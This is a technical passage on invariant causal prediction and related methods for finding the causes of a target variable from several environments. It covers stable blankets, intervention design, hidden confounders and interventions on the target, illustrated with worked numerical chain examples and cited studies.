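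With unlimited data, the answer contains only ancestors of Y. An invariant set that includes non-ancestors is not minimal, because it stays invariant without them. Removing them could break invariance only by opening a path from E to Y that they had blocked. Every variable on such a path leads either to Y or to a collider that is an ancestor of Y, so the path contains only ancestors of Y and none of the removed variables. The answer also contains everything that ICP returns, and the two are equal only when ICP's output is an invariant set.

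We cannot tell from the search which of A and X acts on Y directly. This may not matter much to someone who wants to change Y, since changing either A or X would change it, though the effect of A has to pass through X.

To return its larger set, invariant ancestry search needs a better test than ICP does. A false acceptance can only shrink ICP's intersection, but it can add a variable with no effect on Y to the ancestry search's union. In environments A and B, for example, 200 observations per environment are usually enough for ICP's fast test to reject the empty set but not {X₂}. ICP then returns nothing, while the ancestry search returns both X₁ and X₂, even though X₂ is an effect of Y. Mogensen and colleagues prove their guarantee only in the limit of large samples, and their method must correct for the number of sets tested, which ICP doesn't require.

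To limit such errors, they suggest testing the empty set at a much stricter level than the others, so that the search goes ahead only if the environments clearly affect Y. They tried this on the yeast data that Peters and colleagues had used to test ICP, setting the level for the empty set at 10⁻¹² and looking only for single genes that pass by themselves. The empty set passed for 3,631 of the 6,170 target genes, so they dropped those targets. Among the rest they found 23 pairs of a gene and a supposed ancestor, of which 7 were correct by the earlier criterion, compared with 6 of ICP's 8. That success rate of 30% is about three times what random pairs would give, but 16 of the pairs were wrong, compared with 2 of ICP's. At stricter levels for the empty set, 10⁻¹⁵ and below, more than 80% of the pairs were correct, but the search found at most five pairs.

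One can also use prediction error to choose among the minimally invariant sets. Nguyen and Sabuncu (2024), in *Efficient Identification of Direct Causal Parents via Invariance and Minimum Error Testing*, prove that no set without descendants of Y predicts Y better than Y's parents do. In the chain, the residual variance is 1 with X and 2 with A, so their method correctly returns X, even though no environment disturbed X directly.

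They also claim, too strongly, that the method finds all the parents whenever each parent is a descendant of E. If we add an arrow from A to Y in the chain, A and X are both parents, but {A} alone still passes because A is the only variable that the environments disturb. The method tries small sets first and skips any set that contains one already accepted, so it never considers {A, X} and misses X. They wrongly assume in the proof that no proper subset of the parents can be invariant.

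### Undisturbed descendants

With unlimited data, ICP never returns a descendant of Y. But many methods look for the invariant set that predicts Y best, and for them descendants are a serious problem. The running example needs one more environment to show this. From here on, let C be an environment that is like A except that the noise of X₂ has variance 4. (It replaces the C of the pooling example.)

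| Environments | Sets that pass | ICP returns | Best-predicting invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | empty set, {X₁} | nothing | {X₁} |
| A and B | {X₁}, {X₁, X₂} | X₁ | {X₁, X₂} |
| A, B and C | {X₁} | X₁ | {X₁} |

Y has variance 2 in both A and C, so the empty set passes and ICP returns nothing. {X₂} fails because its slope drops from 2/3 to 1/3. {X₁, X₂} fails because the best weights on X₁ and X₂ change from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. Only the empty set and {X₁} pass, and {X₁} predicts Y better.

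In A and B, ICP is right, but the best-predicting set wrongly includes X₂. X₂ improves the prediction and its weight does not change, so it looks like a second direct cause. We can call it a *spurious parent*, a variable that looks like a direct cause in the available environments but isn't one. In C, this mistake would make the prediction worse, since 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ has an error variance of 1.25, compared with 1 for X₁ alone. Adding C to the data reveals in advance that X₂ is not a direct cause.

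Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, work out which variables survive in general. They call the result the *stable blanket*. To find it, one first discards every child of Y that the environments disturb directly, along with all its descendants. The stable blanket then consists of the parents of Y, the children that remain, and the other parents of those children. If the environments disturb nothing, it contains every variable that helps to predict Y. If they disturb every variable except Y, only the parents are left. (Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, extends the construction to graphs with unmeasured variables and feedback loops.)

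The other parents of a surviving child can be spurious, and they are particularly misleading because they may have no connection with Y. Suppose that a new variable Z, independent of X₁ and Y and with variance 1, also feeds into X₂, so that X₂ := Y + Z + noise. Subtracting Z from X₂ gives a less noisy measure of Y, so the best prediction in A and B is now 0.5 X₁ + 0.5 X₂ − 0.5 Z. The weights are stable, but changing Z would not change Y.

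Disturbing Z also changes X₂, but that is not enough to rule out X₂ as a cause of Y. If a new environment changes the variance of Z, {X₁, X₂} fails, but {X₁, X₂, Z} still passes because the equation for X₂ is the same as before. In the original chain, the variance of X₂ already rises from 3 to 6 between environments A and B without ruling it out. Ruling out a child of Y requires an environment that acts on that child's own equation.

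Pfister and colleagues mainly want predictions that stay reliable in new environments, so for them a surviving descendant is not necessarily an error. In one application, they used protein measurements from the livers of mice on a low-fat or high-fat diet to look for genes related to Hmgcs1, which is involved in making cholesterol. Many of the genes they selected belong to the cholesterol pathway or an adjacent one. A gene downstream of Hmgcs1 would be a good find for that purpose, as long as diet doesn't disturb it, but a bad choice for someone who wanted to change the activity of Hmgcs1.

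Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, search for a stable, accurate prediction by minimizing a single quantity, the squared prediction errors in all environments plus a penalty. The penalty grows when a variable used in the prediction is correlated with the remaining errors in some environment, which discourages variables such as X₂. The squared errors keep the method from choosing the empty set. With a heavy enough penalty and unlimited data, the method finds the true coefficients if the best linear prediction differs between at least two environments for every set containing a variable that is correlated with the noise of Y, pooled over environments.

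This condition doesn't require a set to fail just because it lacks a parent. The condition holds in environments A and C, where nothing disturbs X₁, and the method would correctly return X₁. It fails in environments A and B, where the weights on X₁ and X₂ stay at 0.5 each. Gu and colleagues call variables like X₂ *endogenously spurious*, because they help predict the noise of Y and so bias the estimated coefficients. Other non-parents, such as the variable A in the chain E → A → X → Y, are *exogenously spurious*. With enough data, their weight is zero once the prediction includes the parents, so they do little harm.

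The intersection that ICP returns and the best-predicting invariant set need different disturbances. For ICP to find all the parents of Y, the environments must disturb each parent, or another ancestor of Y that the parent affects. For the best-predicting invariant set to contain only parents, they must disturb the children of Y. An investigator who knew which kind of disturbance the environments supplied could choose the method accordingly, but that requires knowing which variables are upstream of Y and which are downstream, and this is usually what the investigator is trying to find out. ICP is safer when this is unknown, because it returns too few variables if the parents have not been disturbed enough, and an empty result at least shows that something is missing. The best-predicting set includes a false cause if the children have not been disturbed, and more data from the same environments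 will only make that variable's coefficient look more certain.

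## How few environments are enough, and which to add next

Two environments can be enough for ICP to find every parent of Y, if they differ in the right variables. Even with fifty environments, ICP returns nothing if they differ only in variables downstream of Y, because Y then has the same distribution in all of them and the empty set passes. The formula for ICP's output implies that, for each parent of Y, the environments must disturb either that parent or one of its children that is also an ancestor of Y. If no effects cancel, one extra environment can do this for every parent as well as ten can. If a parent affects Y only through its direct arrow, it has no such child, so the environments must disturb the parent itself.

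### One predictor at a time

Peters and colleagues give conditions under which ICP returns exactly the parents of Y, even if effects cancel. An experimenter intervenes on each of the p predictors separately, which makes p + 1 environments with the baseline. Each intervention either fixes the predictor at a value other than its baseline mean or changes the mean or variance of its noise. The result also assumes linear relations, normal noise, unlimited data, no unmeasured relevant variables and no intervention on Y.

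The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that a set S passes although it lacks a parent of Y. The error of the prediction from S is a weighted sum of the predictors plus the noise of Y, where each weight is the predictor's true coefficient minus its coefficient in the regression. At least one weight isn't zero. Among the predictors with non-zero weights, we pick one that affects none of the others. The experiment on that predictor changes its term in the sum but not the other terms, so the errors can't have the same distribution as in the baseline, and S fails.

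In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, for instance, the error of predicting Y from X₂ is X₁ − ⅔X₂ plus the noise of Y. X₂ affects neither X₁ nor Y, so the experiment on X₂ is certain to rule out {X₂}. For the empty set, only X₁ has a non-zero weight, and the experiment on X₁ rules out the empty set.

Changing one variable per environment is safer because simultaneous changes can cancel. Suppose Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, where X₁ and X₂ are independent with variances 1 and 2, and a second environment swaps their variances. The variance of Y stays the same, so the empty set passes the invariance test even though both parents changed.

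Peters and colleagues also show why an experiment must not fix a predictor at its baseline mean. In their example, X₂ := −X₁ + noise and Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, with all means zero and the noise of X₁ and X₂ equally distributed. The direct effect of X₁ on Y cancels its effect through X₂, so in the baseline Y equals the noise of X₂ plus its own noise. If one experiment fixes X₁ at 0 and another fixes X₂ at 0, Y has the same distribution in all three environments, so ICP accepts the empty set and identifies no causes. If the second experiment had fixed X₂ at 1, the mean of Y would have shifted and ICP would have rejected the empty set.

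Peters and colleagues expect that, in practice, ICP usually won't need interventions on every predictor. An intervention on a descendant of Y only rules out that descendant as a parent, and an intervention on a variable unrelated to all the others is useless.

### All predictors at once

Peters and colleagues also prove that two environments are enough if the second randomly disturbs the noise of every predictor. For each observation in the second environment, the noise of each predictor is multiplied by its own random factor, drawn independently from a continuous distribution. Random shifts also work. A biologist creates roughly this kind of environment by pooling data from many gene deletions with unintended side effects into one data set.

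In the baseline, the prediction errors are normally distributed. In the second environment, the errors from a set that lacks a parent include a normal noise term times a random factor, and such a product isn't normal. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that a sum of independent terms can be normal only if every term is. The errors must therefore differ in shape between the environments, even if their variances are equal.

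ICP's usual tests can miss this, though, because they compare only slopes and variances. If Y has a single parent and the square of its random factor averages exactly 1, the variance of Y is the same in both environments and the tests accept the empty set. A test of the whole distribution would eventually reject the empty set, but detecting a difference in the tails takes a lot of data.

### One disturbance for all the parents

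Sometimes it's enough to intervene on a single variable. A parent of Y is called the youngest if it affects none of the other parents. Peters and colleagues prove that if every other parent has an arrow into the youngest one, a single intervention on the youngest lets ICP find all of Y's parents, however many there are.

This happened in the fertility example, where the disease disturbed only infant mortality but ICP also found income. With five parents, the youngest carries some information about each of the other four, and disturbing it changes how much information it carries.

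The result requires that no effects cancel exactly. Peters and colleagues assume that the coefficients and noise variances come from a continuous distribution, so exact cancellation has probability zero. In practice, it matters more which variables affect which. If schooling affected fertility directly but had no effect on infant mortality, the disease would not help ICP identify schooling as a cause. ICP can use the intervention without knowing which variable it targeted, but an experimenter who wants to intervene on the youngest parent has to know which variable that is.

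### Conditions for newer estimators

Many newer methods return one best set instead of an intersection, so they also need the environments to rule out the effects of Y. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* gives conditions that can be checked by hand. In its model, the parents of Y are mutually independent, and Y := Σ βⱼXⱼ + noise. Every other predictor is an effect of Y, with coefficient αⱼ and noise variance sⱼ². The coefficients βⱼ and the distribution of Y's noise are the same in every environment, but the other quantities may differ.

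Take a set that lacks the parents in a group M and contains nothing else that is wrong. At least two environments must differ in one of the sums

Σ βⱼμⱼ  or  Σ βⱼ²σⱼ²  (over the parents in M),

where μⱼ and σⱼ² are the mean and variance of Xⱼ. These sums are the mean and variance that the missing parents add to the prediction error. For a set that contains all the parents and also a group D of effects of Y, at least two environments must differ in

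Σ αⱼ²/sⱼ²  (over the effects in D),

which measures how much the effects reveal about Y. A third condition excludes sets in which effects of Y exactly make up for missing parents.

For the chain, environments A and B meet the condition for the missing parent, because β²σ² rises from 1 to 4, but not the condition for the extra effect, because α²/s² is 1 in both. A and C meet the condition for the extra effect, because α²/s² falls from 1 to ¼, but not the one for the missing parent, because β²σ² stays at 1. A and a single environment that changed both quantities would meet both conditions.

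These conditions apply to every possible M and D, including those with a single member. They therefore require each parent's own mean or variance to change in some environment, and the same for how well each effect of Y reveals Y. Disturbing the youngest parent doesn't help here, because the model has no arrows between parents. A single extra environment can supply all the changes, as long as they don't cancel in the sums. They do cancel in the example with the swapped variances, since 1 + 2 = 2 + 1. The conditions are sufficient, but the method may also work in some cases that violate them.

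Environment invariant least squares has a weaker requirement because the parents can stay undisturbed. Neural adversarial invariance learning has much the same requirement, but for whole regression functions instead of linear coefficients. It trains one network to predict Y and others to detect patterns in the errors.

NegDRO is a method for environments that add independent noise to the predictors. It gives some environments' squared errors negative weights, which penalizes predictions that do better in one environment than in another. If an environment adds noise to every predictor, this can work for the same reason as separate experiments. Any wrong coefficients let some of the added noise into the prediction errors, so only the true coefficients have the same error in that environment as in the baseline.

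### A whole graph from three environments

Recent work tries to identify the whole causal graph instead of the parents of one target. Montagna (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle*, proves that a baseline and two auxiliary environments are enough, whatever the number of variables, in a setting where only the noise changes between environments and all the equations stay the same.

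A linear example shows how a second environment can reveal which variable is the cause. Suppose that Y := X + noise, where X and the noise both have variance 1 in the baseline but variances 2 and 4 in an auxiliary environment. The slope of Y on X is 1 in both environments, while the slope of X on Y falls from ½ to ⅓, so X must be the cause. ICP would reject {X} because the noise of Y has changed, but we can still infer the direction from the slopes. If both variances had doubled, neither slope would have changed, and we could not have inferred the direction. For linear relations, a single auxiliary environment is enough as long as every noise variance changes by a different factor.

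Montagna allows equations such as X₂ := X₁²·U₂ + arctan(U₂), for which no regression slope represents the mechanism. He uses the curvature of the logarithm of the joint density, at the point where every noise term is at its mean. Part of this curvature comes from the noise and part from the way the equations stretch and compress the space of values. The second part is the same in every environment, so subtracting each auxiliary environment from the baseline removes it and leaves

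JᵀΩ₁J  and  JᵀΩ₂J.

J contains the derivative of each noise term with respect to each variable, and its off-diagonal entries are zero wherever the graph has no arrow. Ω₁ and Ω₂ are diagonal and contain the changes in 1/variance for each noise term. One difference matrix fits many possible J, but two together usually determine J up to the scale and order of its rows, and the order is then fixed because the graph has no loops. A nonlinear model needs one more environment than a linear one because one environment serves as the baseline subtracted from the others.

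Suppose that a second auxiliary environment in the linear example has variances 4 and 2. The two matrices, apart from their sign, are

| | X column, first matrix | Y column, first matrix | X column, second matrix | Y column, second matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X row | 5/4 | −3/4 | 5/4 | −1/2 |
| Y row | −3/4 | 3/4 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

In the Y column, the X entry is −1 times the Y entry in both matrices. In the X column, the Y entry is −3/5 of the X entry in the first matrix and −2/5 in the second. The ratio is constant only in the Y column, which shows that Y is the effect.

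For this to work, each of the two auxiliary environments must change the variance of every noise term, and the ratio of the two changes in 1/variance must differ from variable to variable. Montagna also assumes normal noise, no unmeasured common causes, and equations that determine the noise terms from the values of the variables. His environments may only rescale the noise, and he says that shifts in its mean carry no information. This is true for linear relations if any noise term may shift, because either causal direction can then explain a shift. ICP can use such shifts because it assumes that the noise of Y stays the same.

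In simulations with two variables and 2,000 observations per environment, Montagna's method nearly always found the right causal direction, including for linear relations with normally distributed noise. Using six or nine environments didn't reliably improve on three. The method recovered the causal order of linear systems with up to 50 variables, but on nonlinear systems it did worse as the number of variables grew, and Montagna tested no more than five.

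In *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, Montagna and Locatello (2026) no longer require normal noise or pure rescaling. They use the slope of the log density instead of its curvature, and again subtract its value in each auxiliary environment from its value in the baseline. For a variable that affects no others, the ratio of the two differences depends only on that variable's own noise, so it is independent of all other variables. For any other variable, the ratio generally also depends on the noise of its effects. One can therefore find a variable without effects, remove it and repeat until the full causal order is known. They prove that three environments also determine the equations, up to a relabelling of the noise, which is enough to answer counterfactual questions about individual cases.

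| | ICP, all predictors disturbed at once | Montagna | Montagna and Locatello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Equations | linear | any invertible | any invertible |
| Noise in the baseline | normal | normal | any positive density |
| Changes to the noise | random scaling or shifts | scaling only | almost any |
| Noise of Y | must stay the same | must change | must change |
| What is identified | parents of Y | whole graph | whole graph |

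No set of environments can meet both ICP's requirement for the noise of Y and that of the other two results. The result for whole graphs is also less economical than the number three suggests. With twenty variables, the two auxiliary environments must between them make forty changes to the noise. The number of environments stays constant only because each one disturbs everything. (When the variables themselves must be learned from raw inputs, general results need more environments as the number of hidden factors grows.)

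Different countries or hospitals may well differ in every noise term, but an experiment that deletes one gene probably doesn't change them all. Montagna and Locatello illustrate their framework with a well-known comparison of New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage, and Pennsylvania, which did not. The example doesn't seem to fit the framework well. It has two environments rather than three, and it shows the effect of the wage because other influences on employment stayed comparable, which is closer to what ICP requires.

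Montagna and Locatello show that one can detect from the data when some noise terms haven't changed, but they leave open how much of the graph is still identifiable in that case. They tested their method on random graphs with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment. About 10% of the arrows contradicted the estimated order in the smallest graphs, and about 30% did in the largest. Four standard methods did no better than a random order, but the comparison is not very informative because those methods rely on data from a single environment. The main tests also used normal noise, so they don't test the theorem's most important improvement on Montagna's.

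### Choosing the next experiment

An experimenter who can choose what to disturb can plan the environments one at a time. Gamella and Heinze-Deml (2020), in *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, run ICP after each experiment and use the sets of variables that passed its invariance test to choose the next intervention target. They consider a direct intervention on a parent ideal because it guarantees that ICP will find that parent, and they propose three rules for making such an intervention more likely.

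- **Markov rule:** Choose only from the variables that help to predict Y once all the others are known. With unlimited data these are the parents of Y, its children and the children's other parents.
- **Empty-set rule:** If the distribution of Y is the same in the latest experiment as in the baseline, the target of that experiment is not upstream of Y, so never choose it again.
- **Ratio rule:** Skip any variable that belongs to fewer than half of the sets that passed, at least for this round.

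The ratio rule works because adding an ancestor of Y to an invariant set never destroys its invariance. An added variable can destroy invariance only if it is a common effect on a path between E and Y. If that variable is an ancestor of Y, the set must already contain a variable on the way from it to Y, since otherwise E would affect Y through it. But conditioning on that later variable already opens the path at the common effect, so the original set could not have been invariant. Every invariant set without the ancestor therefore stays invariant when the ancestor is added, which means the ancestor belongs to at least half of all invariant sets. Variables that aren't ancestors can also appear in half of the invariant sets, so the rule excludes only some of them.

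Suppose the first experiment on our chain changes the noise of X₂, which gives environments A and C. The empty set and {X₁} pass. X₂ belongs to neither, and the distribution of Y hasn't changed, so both the ratio rule and the empty-set rule exclude X₂. That leaves X₁ as the next target, and disturbing it gives the right answer.

Gamella and Heinze-Deml first simulated 1,000 linear systems of 15 variables with unlimited data. With randomly chosen targets, ICP needed an average of 8.9 interventions to find exactly the parents. The Markov rule cut this to 3.5, and adding the ratio rule cut it to 3.2. Most of the reduction came from the Markov rule, which uses an ordinary regression on the baseline data.

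That regression was less reliable with finite data. In 300 systems of 12 variables, with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per experiment, the Markov rule did well at first. But when the regression missed a parent, the rule never selected that parent as a target and kept repeating uninformative experiments. The empty-set rule did well at all three sample sizes. Random choice was clearly worse than most of the rules in the early rounds, but it was the most robust when the number of experiments was unlimited, because a mistaken test couldn't permanently exclude a parent.

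These mistakes can waste experiments, but they don't weaken ICP's guarantee. Gamella and Heinze-Deml divide α by the planned number of rounds, so the final answer contains a false cause with probability at most α. This makes the individual tests stricter. With α = 0.01 and 50 rounds, each round runs at 0.0002. They also compared the empty-set rule with ABCD, a Bayesian method for choosing experiments, giving both 1,000 baseline observations and 10 per experiment. ABCD gave better estimates in the first few rounds but included more false causes. Active ICP often returned the empty set early on and came close to the exact answer after 50 rounds.

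The rules don't use the result on the youngest parent. They choose at random among the remaining candidates, even though disturbing one parent may reveal several others while disturbing another may reveal only that parent.

### Keeping a probability for each set

ICP's intersection doesn't show how many sets are still in contention or how plausible each one is. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, instead give every set S a probability. They start with a prior p(S) and multiply it, for each observation, by the ratio

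g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S).

Here p_e is the distribution of Y given X_S fitted in that observation's own environment, and g is the same conditional distribution fitted to all environments together. If S is invariant, the two agree and the ratio stays near 1. Otherwise, the pooled fit is worse, and the probability of S shrinks with every batch of data.

In environments A and B of the chain, both {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} are invariant. The posterior probability splits between them depending on the prior and on chance, and more observations from A and B won't resolve the split. Adding environment C would, because {X₁, X₂} is not invariant there. Wu and colleagues report the same pattern in a synthetic example, where the posterior has several peaks with two environments and concentrates on one set when they add a third.

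The two remaining sets differ only in X₂, so disturbing X₂ in the next experiment will distinguish them. ICP's answer is already correct, and this experiment would only narrow its confidence interval.

Wu and colleagues prove that if only one set of predictors is invariant, the posterior probability of all the others shrinks exponentially, at a rate proportional to the number of observations per environment, the number of environments and a measure of how far the most nearly invariant wrong set is from being invariant. The best environment to add is therefore one that moves that set further from invariance, even if it has little effect on the others. In simulations with three predictors, the posterior settled on the true set faster when each environment disturbed more of the predictors.

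The assumption that only one set is invariant is strong, because any measured variable that is neither a parent nor a descendant of Y can join the parents without breaking invariance. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* handles predictors unrelated to Y with a second step that removes variables that contribute nothing to the prediction. When several sets remain, Wu and colleagues recommend reporting each variable's probability of belonging to the invariant set, rather than a single best set. These probabilities depend on the prior and lack ICP's guarantee against false causes.

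### Knowing when to stop

In the simulations, active ICP needed an average of 3.2 interventions to reach the right answer, but an experimenter who doesn't already know that answer wouldn't know to stop there. Checking that ICP's answer passes its own invariance test isn't enough, because an answer can pass and still leave out a cause. In the earlier chain with an added arrow from A to Y, for example, {A} passes if the experiments have disturbed only A, but ICP has missed X.

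With unlimited data and no exact cancellations, the experimenter can safely stop once they have intervened directly on each candidate, identified it as a parent of Y, or ruled it out as an ancestor of Y. This usually takes fewer than p interventions because the three rules shorten the list of candidates. With finite data, each rule can wrongly exclude a parent, and the only protection is to keep intervening on variables that already look irrelevant.

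## What happens when the assumptions fail

As long as the true parents of Y form an invariant set, ICP can return too few variables but will rarely name a false cause. Peters and colleagues note that if an assumption fails and the parents are no longer invariant, ICP returns nothing when every other set also fails the invariance test, but may name a false cause when some wrong set passes.

### Effects that cancel

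When effects cancel, ICP may return no causes, but its guarantee holds because the parents still pass the test. In the earlier example, with X₂ := −X₁ + noise and Y := X₁ + X₂ + noise, the empty set passed because fixing either predictor at 0 left the distribution of Y unchanged.

A different kind of intervention solves the problem. Suppose all three noise terms have variance 1 in the baseline, one experiment quadruples the noise variance of X₁, and another quadruples that of X₂. The experiment on X₂ raises the variance of Y from 2 to 5, which rules out both the empty set and {X₁}. The experiment on X₁ changes the slope of Y on X₂ from ½ to ⅕, which rules out {X₂}. ICP then returns both parents.

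Coefficients drawn at random would never cancel exactly, but near-cancellation is almost as bad. If X₂ := −0.9 X₁ + noise, the variance of Y is 2.01 in the baseline and 2 in each of the two experiments that fix a predictor at 0. By a rough calculation, the fast test would need more than a million observations per environment to have a good chance of rejecting the empty set. Near-cancellation can also arise by design. For example, a thermostat makes the heating offset the weather, so the indoor temperature hardly depends on the outdoor temperature.

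### Hidden common causes

Many hidden variables do not break invariance. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) shows that a hidden variable between X and Y preserves invariance if no environment intervenes on it. If infant mortality affects fertility only through parents' unmeasured expectations about how many children will survive, infant mortality counts as a direct cause among the measured variables. A hidden parent of Y that is unrelated to the measured parents also preserves invariance if no environment intervenes on it, because it acts as part of Y's noise.

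If the environments disturb a hidden parent of Y, no set of measured variables can block its effect on Y. With unlimited data, the tests reject every set and ICP returns no variables. But in the simulations in *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types* (2023), ICP exceeded its nominal 5% error rate in small samples because the tests could not reliably reject all the wrong sets.

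A hidden common cause of Y and one of its parents can make ICP give a wrong answer even with unlimited data. Peters and colleagues give an example with the graph E → X₁ → X₂ → Y, in which a hidden variable H also affects both X₂ and Y. For a numerical version, let X₂ := X₁ + H + noise and Y := X₂ + H + noise. H and the noise terms have variance 1, and X₁ has variance 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second.

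| Set | Slopes, first environment | Slopes, second environment | Residual variance, first | Residual variance, second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | none | 7 | 10 | fails |
| {X₁} | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | passes |
| {X₂} | 4/3 | 7/6 | 5/3 | 11/6 | fails |
| {X₁, X₂} | −1/2, 3/2 | −1/2, 3/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | passes |

Y's only parent among the predictors is X₂, but {X₂} fails the invariance test because X₂ is a common effect of X₁ and H, so conditioning on it opens the path E → X₁ → X₂ ← H → Y. ICP returns X₁, which is not a parent of Y because it affects Y only through X₂.

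X₁ is at least an ancestor of Y, and Peters and colleagues prove that it must be if faithfulness holds. As in invariant ancestry search, removing the non-ancestors of Y from an invariant set leaves it invariant, even if some of the other variables are hidden. Some invariant set therefore contains only ancestors of Y, and so does the intersection of all invariant sets. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) extends the causal interpretation of ICP to systems with hidden common causes and feedback loops, again assuming faithfulness. ICP's ordinary guarantee doesn't need faithfulness, so cancellation is a greater risk when there are hidden common causes.

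When the assumptions fail, adding an environment can also make the result worse. If a third environment changed the noise of X₂, all four sets in the table would fail the invariance test, and ICP would no longer return even X₁.

### Comparing only the residuals

The ordinary invariance test requires the prediction error to be independent of the predictors. The true coefficient in the example does not meet this requirement, because Y − X₂ equals H plus noise, and H also affects X₂. But the distribution of Y − X₂ is the same in both environments. Peters and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis for a set S, that some coefficients γ, zero outside S, give Y − Xγ the same distribution in every environment.

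If the environments affect neither H nor Y's own equation, the true parents satisfy this hypothesis, so the intersection of all sets that pass keeps its guarantee. In the example, {X₂} now passes with coefficient 1, but {X₁} still passes. The intersection is therefore empty, which means the weaker test no longer returns the false cause but does not identify the true one.

Finding it requires environments that disturb more. Peters and colleagues prove that two are enough if the second adds random shocks to the predictors that are independent of everything else and have a full-rank covariance matrix, meaning that they aren't confined to certain combinations of the predictors. The true coefficients remove the shocks from Y − Xγ completely, while any others leave part of them in and make Y − Xγ more variable in the second environment. In the example, separate shocks to X₁ and X₂ would leave γ₁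 = 0 and γ₂ = 1 as the only solution.

The weaker test improves on the standard use of an instrumental variable, which is a variable that affects Y only through the predictors. The usual two-stage regression works only if the instrument changes the mean of the predictor, and a single binary instrument can handle only one predictor. With the weaker test, a change in variance is enough for any number of predictors.

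The drawback is that the coefficients are harder to compute. Ordinary regression no longer gives the right ones, because the errors are correlated with the predictors. In general one must try a grid of possible values, whose size grows exponentially with the number of predictors. For environments that only add shocks, Borriero and colleagues point to the causal Dantzig, which has an explicit formula for the coefficients.

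*Switching Regression Models and Causal Inference* (2018) offers another solution when the hidden variable takes only a few values, such as two unrecorded subtypes of a disease. It models Y as a mixture of regressions, one for each hidden value, and tests whether these regressions are the same across environments. The method has to estimate the mixture first, and its guarantee against false causes holds only in the limit of large samples.

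### Environments that disturb the target

If an environment changes Y's own equation, E has a direct arrow into Y, and no set of predictors can block it. The true parents then fail the test because their relation to Y has changed. With faithfulness and enough data, every set fails and ICP returns no causes, a response Bühlmann calls conservative.

This can be too optimistic with realistic amounts of data. In *Identifying Direct Causes using Intervened Target Variable*, Du, Xiang and Soloveychik (2023) simulated 200 data sets, each with five environments and 300 observations per environment. The environments shifted Y and changed the coefficients of all its parents. ICP never found the exact set of parents, and its output contained only true parents in 30.5% of cases. This figure was 43.5% when the environments also shifted four randomly chosen predictors.

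The likely reason is that an effect of Y can look almost invariant. For example, in the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, let X₁ have variance 1 and let X₂ equal Y plus noise of variance 0.1. If the second environment raises the noise variance of Y from 1 to 4, the residual variance for {X₁} also rises from 1 to 4, so the test easily rejects the true parent. But X₂ follows Y so closely that the residual variance for {X₂} is about 0.1 in both environments. With 300 observations in each, the fast test usually accepts {X₂} and {X₁, X₂} and rejects the other two sets. ICP then identifies X₂, an effect of Y, as a cause of Y. Rejecting {X₂} reliably would take tens of thousands of observations per environment.

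In the yeast study, Peters and colleagues guarded against wrong assumptions by discarding a target unless at least one set passed comfortably. This check would seldom help here, because {X₂} passes comfortably.

A better safeguard exists if only a few environments disturb Y, even if nobody knows which. If at most V environments do, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set when it is invariant after leaving out some V environments. With five environments and V = 1, for example, a set passes if it is invariant in any four. The true parents pass because the environment that disturbed Y can be left out. However, wrong sets also get more chances to pass. If only one environment disturbs a parent, leaving out that environment may let a set without that parent pass. With two environments and V = 1, every set passes.

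### When the coefficients differ

Sometimes the causes of Y affect it with a different strength in every environment, so leaving out a few environments doesn't help. Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, give the example of a disease whose risk factors do more damage in countries with poor health care. Their method, local ICP, lets the coefficients of a linear relation differ freely between environments but requires the noise of Y to have the same distribution in all of them. It fits a separate regression in each environment and compares only the residual variances.

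Suppose the coefficient of X₁ is 1 in one environment and 2 in another, and that X₁ and the noise of Y have variance 1 in both. Ordinary ICP rejects {X₁} because the slope changes. Local ICP accepts {X₁} because the residual variance is 1 in both environments, and it rejects the empty set because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5. Local ICP can therefore use the change in the mechanism, which violates ordinary ICP's assumptions, to help identify the cause.

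Mey and Castro prove that with two environments and unlimited data, their approach rules out every set that lacks a parent, except for combinations of coefficients and noise variances that have probability zero. In one such combination, the coefficient of X₁ is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. The variance of Y would then be 2 in both, and the empty set would pass. Local ICP would likewise miss a treatment that helps in one country and does equal harm in another.

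Simulations compared the two methods using 100 environments, six candidate variables and two parents. When the coefficients varied, ICP missed at least one parent in 96.7% of runs and named a false cause in 0.7%. Local ICP missed a parent in 3.3% and named a false cause in 7%, within its permitted 10%. ICP named few causes of any kind here, but it named many false ones in the simulations of Du and colleagues, perhaps because 100 environments made it easier to reject every set.

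When the coefficients did not vary and only one of the 100 environments differed from the rest, local ICP missed a parent in 70.3% of runs, compared with 50.3% for ICP. Noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution sometimes pushed local ICP's false positive rate above 10%. More seriously, local ICP still can't handle a change in the noise of Y, which would make even the true parents fail the invariance test.

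### Using an effect of the target

An effect of Y can reveal how Y's equation has changed. Du and Xiang (2022), in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response*, use this idea in what they call the *invariant matching property*. Their first example has the equations

Y := aX₁ + X₂ + noise  and  X₃ := Y + X₁ + noise,

where X₁, X₂ and both noise terms have variance 1 and a differs between environments. The best prediction of Y from all three variables is ½(a − 1)X₁ + ½X₂ + ½X₃, so it changes with a. But a also affects the best prediction of X₃ from X₁ and X₂, which is (1 + a)X₁ + X₂. If we call this second prediction M, the first equals

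½M − X₁ + ½X₃,

and a has disappeared from the weights. Two environments with different values of a are enough to learn these weights. In a new environment one can estimate M without observing Y, and then use the weights to predict Y.

This requires that Y affect at least one measured variable and that the equation for that variable be stable enough. In the example, the match fails if the coefficients in the equation for X₃ change. It also fails if the noise variance of Y changes, but a simpler match still holds: the prediction of Y from its parents alone, aX₁ + X₂, always equals M − X₁.

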